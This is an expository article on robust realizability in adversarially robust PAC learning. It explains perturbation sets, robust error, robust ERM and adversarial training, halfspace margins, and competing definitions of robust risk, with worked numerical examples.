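# Robust realizability: assuming that a hypothesis class contains an adversarially robust classifier

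## Background: learning a classifier that withstands small changes to its input

In machine learning theory, robust realizability is the assumption that the set of classifiers under study includes one that labels essentially every input correctly, even after an adversary has slightly changed the input. A classifier is a function from inputs, such as images, to labels, such as the names of what the images show. The assumption joins two lines of work that developed separately. One is experimental and began with the discovery that neural networks that classify ordinary images well misclassify almost identical ones. The other is the mathematical study of how many examples a learner needs, which dates from the 1970s and 1980s.

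### Adversarial examples and the perturbation set

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network output a different label. The changed pictures look the same as the originals to a person, but AlexNet classified a series of them as ostriches. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065, less than two of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. The team called such inputs adversarial examples and produced one for every image they tried on every network they studied.

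Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise with standard deviation 1, which made the digits hardly readable, yet about half of them still received the correct label. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random sampling rarely finds the worst input in the neighbourhood of an image, so a useful definition of robustness has to cover every input in that neighbourhood.

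*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of why such tiny changes matter, using only a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum w·x of the pixel values with a threshold. An adversary who can change each pixel by at most ε does the most damage by changing every pixel by exactly ε, in whichever direction pushes the sum towards the wrong side of the threshold. This shifts the sum by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₖ|). If the k weights have average absolute value m, the shift is εmk, so for fixed ε and m it grows with the number of pixels. The paper's linear classifier for telling 3s from 7s in MNIST had an error rate of 1.6% on the original images and 99% when every pixel could change by 0.25, which leaves the digits legible.

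To treat all such cases together, theorists attach to each input x a perturbation set U(x): all the inputs that the adversary may substitute for x. Usually U(x) is a ball, which contains every z within distance ε of x, and ε is then the perturbation radius. Two ways of measuring distance are common:

- In the ℓ∞ norm, U(x) = {z : maxᵢ |zᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε}. Every pixel may change, but none by more than ε.
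- In the ℓ2 norm, U(x) = {z : √(Σᵢ (zᵢ − xᵢ)²) ≤ ε}. The adversary has a total budget and may spend it on a few pixels or spread it over many.

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 balls allow different changes. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. Brightening all of them by 0.1 moves the image a distance of 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 in the ℓ2 norm, while turning one black pixel white moves it a distance of 1 in both. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 therefore contains the first change and excludes the second, and an ℓ2 ball of radius 1 does the reverse. Much of the theory does not depend on which ball is used. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, require only that U(x) be nonempty. In their setting, the adversary perturbs only the test examples.

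### PAC learning

The theoretical half of the background is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Vladimir Vapnik, Alexey Chervonenkis and Leslie Valiant founded. An unknown probability distribution D generates pairs (x, y) of an input and a label, which for simplicity is either −1 or +1. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which x is a medical image and y records whether it shows a certain abnormality. The learner sees n independent examples from D and outputs a classifier h. The ordinary error of h is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example, err(h) = P[h(x) ≠ y].

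No learner can achieve low error on every distribution, so the framework fixes a hypothesis class H, such as all neural networks of a given architecture, and compares the learner with the best classifier in H. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples, the learner's error must be at most α higher than that classifier's. In the name "probably approximately correct", "probably" refers to the confidence 1 − δ and "approximately" to the tolerance α. The same number of examples n must suffice for every distribution that the setting allows.

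Under standard realizability, some classifier in H has zero ordinary error on D, and the learner must reach error at most α. The agnostic setting does not assume that such a classifier exists, so the labels may be noisy or follow a rule that no classifier in H matches. The learner instead aims for error close to the lowest achievable in H.

A learner needs fewer examples under realizability, as a finite class H shows. A classifier with error above α labels all n examples correctly with probability less than (1 − α)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−αn). The probability that any such classifier in H does so is therefore below |H|e^(−αn), which falls to δ once n reaches (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))/α. With that many examples, a learner that picks any classifier with no mistakes on the sample gets error at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. In the agnostic setting, every classifier in H may make mistakes on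 the sample, so the learner has to compare observed error rates. Random fluctuations in these rates shrink only in proportion to 1/√n, so distinguishing two classifiers whose errors differ by α takes on the order of 1/α² examples.

Most interesting classes are infinite, and for them the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d replaces ln |H|. A class shatters a set of inputs if its members can label that set in every possible way, and d is the size of the largest set that it shatters. Thresholds on a line output +1 when x ≥ t and −1 otherwise. They can give a single point either label, but for two points a < b, no threshold labels a as +1 and b as −1, so d = 1. Halfspaces in the plane, which put +1 on one side of a straight line and −1 on the other, can label the three corners of a triangle in all eight ways but no set of four points in all sixteen, so d = 3. For halfspaces in k dimensions,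 d = k + 1.

The classical sample sizes, up to constant factors, are:

- (d + log(1/δ))/α under standard realizability;
- (d + log(1/δ))/α² in the agnostic setting.

Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, proved that the realizable figure, which matches lower bounds from the 1980s, is achievable. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), which chooses a classifier in H that makes the fewest errors on the sample, achieves the agnostic figure. For d = 100 and α = 0.01, ignoring constants and the confidence term, the figures are 10,000 examples in the realizable setting and 1,000,000 in the agnostic setting.

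Label noise does not account for the whole gap. Ben-David and colleagues study noiseless labels that follow a fixed rule, which may lie outside H. Earlier work by Ben-David and Urner showed that for some classes of every VC dimension, this setting requires as many samples as the fully agnostic one. For those classes, learning from fewer samples depends on H containing the right rule.

Results on robust learning also involve the dual VC dimension d*, the largest number of classifiers in H such that, for every pattern of labels, some input receives that pattern from them. It is always below 2^(d+1), and for some classes it is nearly that large. But Montasser (2023) notes in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* that d and d* are equal or polynomially related for linear predictors and some neural networks.

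### Robust loss and robust error

The robust loss of a classifier h on an example (x, y) is 1 if the adversary can make h err on it and 0 otherwise:

ℓ(h; x, y) = max over z in U(x) of 1[h(z) ≠ y],

where 1[·] equals 1 when the statement inside holds and 0 when it fails. The robust error of h is the expected value of this loss, that is, the probability that a random example (x, y) has some z in U(x) which h does not label y:

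R(h) = P[there is a z in U(x) with h(z) ≠ y].

For example, suppose inputs are points on a line and ε = 0.5, so U(x) is the interval from x − 0.5 to x + 0.5. Let h be the threshold classifier with t = 0.

| x | y | U(x) | h(x) | Ordinary loss | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | [−2.5, −1.5] | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | +1 | [−0.2, 0.8] | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | +1 | [1, 2] | +1 | 0 | 0 |

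The classifier h labels all three points correctly, so its ordinary error on this sample is 0. The adversary can move the middle point to −0.2, where h outputs −1, so its robust error is 1/3.

For halfspaces, a short formula replaces the search over U(x). If h outputs the sign of w·x + b, the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues implies that h withstands every ℓ∞ perturbation of size at most ε at (x, y) when y(w·x + b) > ε(|w₁| + … + |wₖ|). For the ℓ2 ball, the Euclidean length of w replaces the sum. Deep networks have no comparably simple formula, and computing the robust loss of even one network at one image is a hard optimization problem.

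Robust PAC learning uses the framework above with R(h) in place of err(h). The learner must come within α of the lowest robust error in H, and robust realizability means that this lowest error is zero. If U(x) contains only x, the adversary cannot change the input, so the robust and ordinary definitions coincide.

### Robust empirical risk minimization and adversarial training

The natural counterpart of ERM is robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), which chooses from H a classifier with the fewest robust errors on the training sample:

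ĥ minimizes (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(h; xᵢ, yᵢ) over h in H.

On the three points above, ERM can return any threshold t with −2 < t ≤ 0.3, since all of these label the sample correctly. RERM can return only those with −1.5 < t ≤ −0.2, since only these label every point in all three intervals correctly.

Nobody can carry out this minimization exactly for neural networks. The practical approximation is adversarial training, in the form given in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). It alternates between two steps. First, for each training image x, it uses projected gradient descent to search U(x) for an input with a high loss. This method repeatedly moves the image in the direction that increases the loss and, whenever a move leaves U(x), returns the image to the nearest point inside. Then the algorithm updates the network's parameters to lower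 the loss on the altered images. The paper's best networks trained this way were 89% accurate on MNIST and 46% accurate on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, against the strongest attacks tested.

Adversarial training differs from RERM in three ways. It minimizes the cross-entropy loss, a smooth penalty that rises as the network gives less probability to the correct label, whereas RERM counts mistakes. Its parameter updates may not reach the best network in the class. Its search inside U(x) may also miss a perturbation that fools the network, in which case the training loss underestimates the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which is some evidence that the search is reliable, although they granted that isolated and much worse points could still exist. A theorem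 about RERM therefore applies to adversarial training only as far as these approximations hold.

### Proper and improper learners

ERM and RERM are both proper learners, meaning they always output a member of H. An improper learner may output any classifier. The usual example is a majority vote. If three halfspaces in the plane vote on each point's label, the region where at least two of them output +1 need not be a halfspace. Both kinds of learner are compared with the best member of H.

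In ordinary PAC learning, proper learners need only modestly more data than improper ones. Under standard realizability, the classical sample size guarantee for ERM multiplies d by an extra factor of log(1/α), about 4.6 at α = 0.01. *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024) states that this sample size is the best possible for proper learners. Hanneke removed the extra factor by taking a majority vote over classifiers trained on overlapping parts of the sample. The choice between proper and improper learners matters much more when an adversary is present.

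### Notation

Notation varies across the literature, and ε is the most confusing symbol. Many papers use ε for the target error and another letter for the perturbation radius, so the ε in a rate such as d/ε may not refer to the size of the perturbation. Below, ε is always the radius and α the target error.

| Symbol | Meaning | Usage elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| ε | perturbation radius | γ in Montasser and colleagues |
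| α | target error | ε in Hanneke and in Montasser and colleagues; α is a weight in the training objective of Goodfellow and colleagues |
| δ | allowed probability of failure | the perturbation itself in Mądry and colleagues |
| n | number of training examples | m in Hanneke and in Montasser and colleagues |
| d, d* | VC dimension and dual VC dimension of H | d is the number of input coordinates in Mądry and colleagues |

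## What the assumption says

Robust realizability is a condition on a distribution D over labelled examples, given a hypothesis class H and a perturbation set U(x) for every input x. As Montasser and colleagues define it, the condition holds when H contains a classifier h* with robust risk R(h*) = 0. Equivalently, with probability 1, a random example (x, y) from D satisfies h*(z) = y for every z in U(x). The learner knows H and U but not D or h*, and in the realizable setting it has to succeed only on distributions that meet this condition.

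A slightly weaker version requires only that the infimum of R(h) over H be zero. H must then contain classifiers with robust error arbitrarily close to zero, but it may contain none with robust error exactly zero. *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* (Attias, Hanneke and Mansour, 2022) and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) both use this version. For example, suppose that inputs on a line follow the standard normal distribution, that every label is −1, and that ε = 0.5. A threshold classifier that predicts +1 when x ≥ t makes a robust error whenever x ≥ t − 0.5. The probability of such an error is about 0.0002 for t = 4 and 0.00000002 for t = 6, but it is positive for every finite t.

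The difference has little effect on learning, because a learner sees only finitely many examples. For any fixed h, the chance that h makes a robust error on at least one of n examples is at most nR(h). If the infimum is zero, H contains classifiers for which this bound is arbitrarily small, so with probability 1 some classifier in H is robustly correct on the whole sample. Montasser and colleagues use the infimum version to prove their main positive result. Hanneke and Shaeiri assume in their proof overview that some classifier attains the infimum, and note that the argument extends easily to the general case.

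Robust realizability can also be defined without a distribution. In *Robust Online Learning*, Ashkezari (2026) lets an adversary choose the examples one at a time, and calls a sequence robustly realizable when the infimum over H of the total number of robust errors is zero. For a finite sequence this total is a whole number, so an infimum of zero means that some classifier in H makes no robust errors on it.

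If U(x) always contains x, as a ball centered at x does, robust realizability implies standard realizability, because a classifier that is correct on all of U(x) is correct at x. Attias and colleagues require U(x) to contain x. Montasser and colleagues use a weaker condition that also allows an adversary who must change the input. For example, if the adversary always adds 1 to a point x on a line, a robust classifier must predict x's label at x + 1 but may be wrong at x.

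### Three premises

Robust realizability combines two claims about the data with one about the class:

1. The input determines the label.
2. Examples at different inputs with different labels have disjoint perturbation sets.
3. H contains a classifier that gives every point of each perturbation set the label of the example it belongs to.

All three follow from the definition and allow exceptions of total probability zero. Once the examples on which h* makes a robust error are excluded, no input x can appear with both labels, because h* would have to output both −1 and +1 on U(x). Two examples with different labels also cannot have a point z in both of their perturbation sets, because h* would have to output both labels at z. Conversely, if each input determines its label and the perturbation sets of differently labeled examples are disjoint, the rule "give z the label of the example whose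 perturbation set contains it" never contradicts itself. Apart from measurability conditions, this rule defines a robust classifier, and the only remaining question is whether H contains a classifier that follows it. Points outside all the perturbation sets may receive any label. The rule gives every point in U(x) the label of x, though under a rival definition of robust error that label may be wrong at some of those points.

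The disjointness premise is needed because of the adversary. Ashkezari's analysis focuses on pairs of inputs whose perturbation sets intersect, because a learner who sees a perturbed input z in both sets cannot tell which input produced it. Ashkezari notes that when U(x) = {x}, only identical inputs intersect, so the premise adds nothing to the requirement that the input determine the label. Overlapping sets are harmless when both inputs have the same label or when one of them never occurs. If the perturbation sets are balls of radius ε in Euclidean space, two sets intersect exactly when their centres are at most 2ε apart, and theorems on separation between classes start from this fact.

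A one-dimensional example can show how each premise fails separately. Let x be uniform over the intervals [0, 0.4] and [0.6, 1], with label −1 on the left interval and +1 on the right, and let H contain all thresholds. At ε = 0.08, the adversary can move negative examples no further right than 0.48 and positive examples no further left than 0.52. The threshold t = 0.5 is therefore robust, and remains so for every radius below 0.1.

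| Change to the example | ε | H | Lowest ordinary error in H | Lowest robust error in H | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | all thresholds | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| 10% of inputs fall at 0.5 and get their label from a coin flip | 0.04 | all thresholds | 5% | 5% | the input does not determine the label |
| Larger radius | 0.15 | all thresholds | 0 | 12.5% | perturbation sets with different labels overlap |
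| Smaller class | 0.08 | only t = 0.45 | 0 | 3.75% | H lacks a robust classifier |

In the coin-flip case, the perturbation set of the extra input is [0.46, 0.54]. No other perturbation set overlaps it, because those of the negatives end at 0.44 and those of the positives begin at 0.56. But every classifier misclassifies at least half of the examples at 0.5, and that half is 5% of the data. The threshold 0.45 has a robust error of exactly 5%. The lowest ordinary error is also 5%, so the adversary does not cause the failure.

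Random label noise causes the same problem at every input. In *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise*, Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020) start from a distribution on which some halfspace h* has zero robust error, then flip each label independently with probability η < 1/2. The halfspace h* now has robust error η, because it is wrong on all of U(x) whenever the label of x has flipped. No classifier does better, since any output in U(x) is wrong for one of the two labels, and each label has probability at least η. The learner therefore aims for robust error of η + α.

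With the larger radius, 0.15, the adversary can move both a negative example at 0.35 and a positive example at 0.65 to 0.5. Whatever label a classifier gives 0.5, it makes a robust error on at least one of them. The same holds for every negative x between 0.3 and 0.4 and the positive at x + 0.3, because the adversary can move both to x + 0.15. These negatives make up 12.5% of the data, and so do the positives paired with them, so every classifier has a robust error of at least 12.5%. Thresholds between 0.45 and 0.55 achieve this minimum, so enlarging H cannot lower it. The threshold 0.5 has this robust error even though it labels every unperturbed input correctly.

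In the last row the data are as favourable as in the first, but H contains only one classifier, the threshold 0.45. Its ordinary accuracy is perfect, yet an adversary with radius 0.08 can push every negative example from 0.37 upwards, 3.75% of the data, to 0.45 or beyond. The classifier withstands perturbations only up to about 0.05, half the radius possible on these data. Adding the threshold 0.5 to H would make the assumption hold again. In ordinary PAC learning the addition would change nothing, because the two thresholds have the same ordinary error.

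### Halfspaces and the margin

Montasser, Goel and colleagues prove, for any norm, that a halfspace is robustly correct on an example exactly when one inequality holds. Let h output the sign of w·x, and let the adversary add any vector v of length at most ε.

The classifier is correct at x + v when y(w·(x + v)) > 0, that is, when y(w·x) + y(w·v) > 0. The adversary wants y(w·v) to be as negative as possible. The lowest value available is −ε‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\*, the dual norm of w, is the largest value of w·u over all vectors u of length at most 1. So h is correct on all of U(x) exactly when

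y(w·x) > ε‖w‖\*.

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 formulas in the background section are the special cases in which ‖w‖\* is, respectively, the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the Euclidean length of w.

Take w = (1, 1), x = (0.5, 0.4) and y = +1, so that y(w·x) = 0.9. In the ℓ∞ norm, ‖w‖\* = 2, and h is robust at x for every radius below 0.9/2 = 0.45. In the ℓ2 norm, ‖w‖\* = √2, and the limit is 0.9/√2, or about 0.64. Subtracting 0.45 from each coordinate moves x to (0.05, −0.05), on the boundary between the two labels. In both norms this is the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary, with length 0.45 in ℓ∞ and about 0.64 in ℓ2.

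Dividing the inequality by ‖w‖\* gives y(w·x)/‖w‖\* > ε. For a correctly classified example, the left-hand side is the margin, the distance from x to the boundary in the adversary's norm. Robust realizability for halfspaces therefore means that a single w has margin greater than ε on almost every example. Attias and colleagues point out that the much older problem of learning linear functions with a margin is a special case of learning under robust realizability.

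The assumption requires a single w to be robust on all the examples. Suppose we add a second example, x = (−0.3, 0.1) with y = −1, and use the ℓ∞ norm. The weights (1, 1) classify both examples correctly, but their margin on the second is only 0.2/2 = 0.1. The weights (1, 0) have margins of 0.5 and 0.3. At ε = 0.2, only the second of these halfspaces is robust on both examples, so the assumption holds for a class that contains both halfspaces.

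Halfspaces also make some differences between perturbation sets irrelevant. If a halfspace gives the correct label at every point of U(x), it does so at every weighted average of those points. Montasser, Goel and colleagues use this to replace any U(x) with its convex hull, the set of all such averages. For example, suppose an adversary in the plane must shift each coordinate by exactly ε, up or down, and so can reach only the four corners of a square. A halfspace that gives the correct label at these corners does so on the whole square, which is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε. A classifier that is wrong only on a small disc inside the square may still be correct at all four corners. Whether a larger perturbation set makes robust realizability harder to satisfy therefore depends on the class.

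### Dependence on the radius

A classifier with zero robust error at radius ε also has zero robust error at every smaller radius, because a ball of radius ε contains every smaller ball with the same centre. The assumption therefore becomes stronger as ε grows. In the example with two intervals and all thresholds, the lowest robust error is zero up to ε = 0.1 and then rises as 2.5(ε − 0.1), reaching 50% at ε = 0.3. From that radius on, no classifier in the class does better than one that outputs the same label everywhere.

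At radius zero the assumption is standard realizability. If the adversary may instead replace any input with any other, only a constant classifier can be robustly correct on anything, so robust realizability requires that practically all examples have the same label. Montasser and colleagues use this case to show that a stronger adversary can make learning easier. They take H to be all classifiers on an infinite set of inputs, a class with infinite VC dimension. No learner can succeed on this class in the ordinary setting, but against this adversary a single example is enough, because it shows the label that practically all the others share. Raising the radius ε makes each classifier's task harder, but it also removes distributions on which the learner has to succeed.

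Whether the assumption holds depends on the distribution, the hypothesis class H, and the perturbation set, including its radius and norm. The claim that a dataset is robustly realizable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the class and the perturbation set. Enlarging H makes the assumption easier to satisfy, but it may also raise the VC dimension and therefore the number of examples a learner needs.

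Hanneke and Shaeiri describe tolerant robust learning, a variant that compares the learner's robust error at radius ε with the best robust error in H at a somewhat larger radius. The realizability assumption is stronger here, because H must contain a classifier that is robust at the larger radius. In the example with two intervals, let ε = 0.08. The assumption holds if the larger radius is 0.096 (20% above ε), but it fails at 0.12 (50% above ε), where the lowest robust error is 5%.

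### What a sample can show

A sample can refute robust realizability. Under the assumption, with probability 1, some classifier in H makes no robust errors on the sample, so RERM finds a minimum of zero. If the true minimum over H is one error or more, the assumption is false for that triple. When the perturbation sets are balls of radius ε in Euclidean space, two training inputs with different labels at most 2ε apart refute the assumption for every class.

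A minimum of zero proves much less. Return to the two intervals with ε = 0.15, where every classifier has robust error of at least 12.5%. Some threshold fits a sample robustly unless the largest negative input and the smallest positive input are within 0.3 of each other. The probability that they are further apart, or that one label is missing, is

(1 − q)ⁿ + nq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹, with q = 0.125.

For n = 10, 64% of samples are compatible with an assumption that is false. For n = 50, about 1% are.

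More data help in this example because the robust error on the sample gets close to its true value for all thresholds at once. The same is true of halfspaces in k dimensions under the usual balls. In their paper on halfspaces, Montasser and colleagues use earlier work to show that, with on the order of (k + log(1/δ))/α² examples, the robust error on the sample is within α of its true value for every halfspace, with probability at least 1 − δ. If some halfspace has zero robust error on a sample of that size, that is good evidence that the lowest robust error in the class is at most α. It doesn't prove that the lowest robust error is exactly zero, because the sample may have missed a rare conflict between examples.

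For other classes, even a low VC dimension does not make a zero minimum informative, as a construction by Montasser and colleagues shows. It uses 2,000 inputs with disjoint perturbation sets, all labeled +1. Each classifier selects some of these inputs and outputs −1 at one point in each selected input's perturbation set, never at the input itself, and +1 everywhere else. No two classifiers share a −1 point, so the VC dimension is at most 1. The class contains only classifiers that select at least 1,000 inputs, and D is uniform over the 2,000 inputs. Every classifier in the class then has perfect ordinary accuracy but robust error of at least 50%. Yet for any sample of 1,000 examples, some classifier in the class selects none of the sampled inputs, so RERM achieves zero robust errors on the sample. The same construction works for larger samples if 2,000 is replaced by a larger number.

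Refuting the assumption from robust training error also requires the true minimum of that error over the hypothesis class. For neural networks, adversarial training only approximates this minimum, so robust errors that remain on the training set do not refute the assumption. Two training inputs that are at most 2ε apart and have different labels still refute it, because that test involves no training.

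## Whether the correct label stays fixed inside the perturbation set

Robust realizability asks for a classifier that gives every z in U(x) the label of x. This is the right demand only if the correct label is the same throughout U(x). Suppose that a rule c gives the true label of every possible input, including inputs that never occur in the data. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2021), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, distinguish two ways to score a classifier h against c:

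- The constant-in-the-ball risk is R_C(h, c) = P[there is a z in U(x) with h(z) ≠ c(x)].
- The exact-in-the-ball risk is R_E(h, c) = P[there is a z in U(x) with h(z) ≠ c(z)].

R_C is the robust error R(h) defined above, with y = c(x). If c is constant on U(x) for almost every x, the two risks are equal for every h. They can differ when the adversary can reach an input z whose true label c(z) is not c(x). Predicting c(z) at that input is an error under R_C, and predicting c(x) is an error under R_E. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) also discusses a third definition, which compares h(z) with h(x) and does not use c. Under that definition, a constant classifier has zero risk, however inaccurate it is.

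Gourdeau and colleagues study inputs that are bit strings. The distance between two strings is the number of positions in which they differ, so an adversary with radius ε may flip up to ε bits. Suppose the first three bits are equal in every example, the true label is the first bit, and ε = 1.

| Classifier | R_C | R_E |
|---|---|---|
| The first bit (the true rule) | 1 | 0 |
| Majority vote of the first three bits | 0 | 1 |

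Which classifier is better depends on what the bits represent. If three sensors record the same fact and the adversary tampers with one reading, the fact has not changed and the majority vote is right. If the first bit is the fact of interest, flipping it should change the label. We cannot tell from the data which case holds, because the first three bits agree in every example.

### The risk of the true rule itself

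The true rule c always has R_E(c, c) = 0, because c agrees with itself at every z. So if H contains c, robust realizability in the exact sense holds for every distribution and every perturbation set, even when the classes are close together. In the constant sense, c can have nonzero robust risk, because its label can change inside a perturbation set.

A parity function selects some of the bits and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1, so flipping any selected bit changes its output. If it selects at least one bit and ε ≥ 1, the adversary can move every input to one with the opposite true label, so R_C(c, c) = 1 under every distribution. Under the uniform distribution, a classifier that always outputs 0 has a constant-in-the-ball risk of only 1/2.

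No classifier has robust error below 1/2, because the inputs form pairs that differ in one selected bit and have different labels but overlapping perturbation sets. Given enough data, RERM on a class that contains both the parities and the constant classifiers would therefore select a constant, which is wrong on half of all inputs, over the parity that is never wrong.

The same thing happens to a lesser degree with monotone conjunctions, which output 1 when all of their l selected bits are 1. Under the uniform distribution with ε = 1, the adversary succeeds against the true conjunction when all l bits are 1 or exactly one of them is 0, so R_C(c, c) = (l + 1)/2^l. A classifier that always outputs 0 has a risk of 1/2^l. For l = 3, the risks are 50% and 12.5%.

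Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) favour the exact definition in the first version of their paper because, they argue, the adversary's power should come from making h and c disagree. In the 2021 version, they give a milder reason, that the exact risk is less well understood. They add that the constant definition suits problems with a margin between the classes, while the exact definition matters more when many inputs may lie near the true boundary.

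The constant definition is still in common use. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) counts an error whenever the adversary can move an input into the opposite class, and the 2026 papers by Ashkezari and by Hanneke and Shaeiri also use the original label for perturbed inputs. One practical advantage is that checking an example requires only h and the label of x, whereas to compute the exact risk, a learner has to know c at inputs outside its training set. The constant definition also makes sense when labels are noisy and no true rule exists.

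### The price of the exact definition

The training labels may give no information about c at perturbed inputs, so a learner can fail in the exact sense no matter how many examples it is trained on. Gourdeau and colleagues show this with dictators, functions that output one fixed bit of the input.

1. Let c₁ output the first bit and c₂ the second. Choose a distribution in which every string begins with 00 or 11, each half of the time, and the other bits are independent coin flips.
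2. On every example c₁ and c₂ give the same label, so a sample of any size looks the same whichever of them is the target.
3. From any example the adversary can flip the first bit. At the resulting z the two dictators disagree, so h(z) is wrong for one of them.
4. Every classifier h therefore satisfies R_E(h, c₁) + R_E(h, c₂) ≥ 1. If a fair coin picks the target, the learner's expected risk is at least 1/2, so for at least one of the two targets its expected risk is at least 1/2.

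Ordinary learning is easy here because both dictators have zero ordinary error, whichever is the target. The distribution is not robustly realizable in the constant sense, because a string that begins with 00 and its counterpart that begins with 11 have different labels but overlapping perturbation sets.

The argument extends far beyond dictators. Gourdeau and colleagues call a class trivial if it contains at most two functions and these differ at every input, so that a single example identifies the target. They prove that only trivial classes are efficiently learnable in the exact sense when the distribution can be anything, even if the adversary may flip just one bit. "Efficiently" here means that the number of examples must be polynomial in the number of bits, 1/α, 1/δ and the size of the target, while computing time is unlimited.

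If two functions agree on one string and disagree on another, then changing the first string into the second one bit at a time must at some step lead from a string where they agree to a neighbour where they disagree. If nearly all the probability is on the last string where they agree, a sample of reasonable size almost never distinguishes the functions, yet flipping one bit of that string produces an input where they differ. Gourdeau and colleagues use a distribution that gives every string positive probability, so the difficulty does not depend on some inputs being impossible.

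In the constant setting, by contrast, Montasser and colleagues proved that every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that such proofs do not carry over to the exact definition. The proofs add points from each U(x) to the sample and give them the label of x, which may be wrong under that definition.

### How many flips a learner can withstand

Restricting the distribution makes exact robustness possible for some classes. Parities, which do worst under R_C, are among the best classes under R_E when the distribution is uniform. Two different parities disagree on at least half of all strings, so a learner that outputs a parity with ordinary error below 1/2 has found the target exactly, and its exact risk is zero at every radius.

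Monotone conjunctions are harder, and the number of bits k (n in the papers) determines the limit. If two conjunctions each select 30 bits, with none in common, a uniformly random string satisfies a given one with probability 2⁻³⁰. In a sample of a million such strings, the probability that no string satisfies either conjunction is above 99.8%. When none does, all the labels are 0 and the learner cannot tell which conjunction is the target.

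Now suppose the adversary can flip up to 15 bits. At least half of all strings have 15 or more ones among the second conjunction's 30 bits, and the adversary can set the rest of those bits to 1. The second conjunction then outputs 1, while the first almost always still outputs 0. The exact risk of one against the other is therefore about 1/2 or more, and any classifier the learner outputs has a risk of about 1/4 or more against at least one of them.

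Gourdeau and colleagues prove that if ε grows faster than log k, no learner can robustly learn monotone conjunctions under the uniform distribution from a polynomial number of examples. If ε grows no faster than log k, a polynomial number is enough. This positive result covers the larger class of 1-decision lists, which test single bits in a fixed order and output the value attached to the first test that succeeds. It also covers every distribution in which flipping one bit changes a string's probability by at most a constant factor.

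The proof of the positive result shows where the logarithm comes from. Under the uniform distribution, two lists whose ordinary disagreement is below 4^(−t) must agree on all strings that both decide within their first t tests. To cause an error, the adversary must push a string past the first t tests of one of the lists. A typical string passes about half of those tests, so this takes about t/2 flips. Choosing t proportional to log k protects against ε of order log k, and the required accuracy of 4^(−t) is only polynomially small in k. The guaranteed radius therefore grows only with the logarithm of the sample size.

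Whether label queries help a learner depends on which strings it may query. If it can ask for the true label of any string, it can identify a monotone conjunction with k queries. It starts from the string of all ones, sets one bit at a time to 0, and notes whether the label changes. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) shows that local queries, which are restricted to strings near the training examples, do not change the log k threshold for conjunctions under the uniform distribution. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives a lower bound of 2^ε examples together with 2^(ε−1) local queries, which is about a million examples and half a million queries when ε = 20.

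Robust learning becomes possible with a stronger oracle that reports whether h and c agree throughout the ball around an example and returns a counterexample if they don't. The 2022 paper uses this oracle to learn halfspaces, including those on real-valued inputs. For images, the oracle would have to find a picture in the ball on which a person would disagree with the classifier, if one exists.

### Perturbations that change the true label

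The choice between R_C and R_E matters on MNIST because norm balls of the usual sizes can cross a true class boundary there. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small changes that make human observers see a different digit while a robust classifier's prediction stays the same. They call the resulting images invariance-based adversarial examples.

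Their algorithm starts from a test image and searches for the closest image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then moves the test image towards that image as far as the radius permits. The team made 100 examples this way for each of several kinds of perturbation. One author also altered 50 test images by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of which were unmodified. The team counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of the evaluators agreed on a label other than the original.

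| ℓ∞ radius | Method | Images with a new label according to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | algorithm | 21% |
| 0.3 | by hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | algorithm | 37% |
| 0.4 | by hand | 88% |

The evaluators all gave the same label to 98 of 100 unmodified digits, and more than 90% of them agreed on the other two. Changing a small number of pixels, each by any amount, worked better than the ℓ∞ algorithm. Evaluators gave a new label to 55 of 100 images changed this way, and those 55 had an average of 26 of their 784 pixels altered.

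Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network proven to have at least 87% robust accuracy on the MNIST test set at ℓ∞ radius 0.4. On the 100 images the algorithm had made at this radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human evaluators only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The guarantee is correct, but it applies to R_C, while the human labels measure something much closer to R_E.

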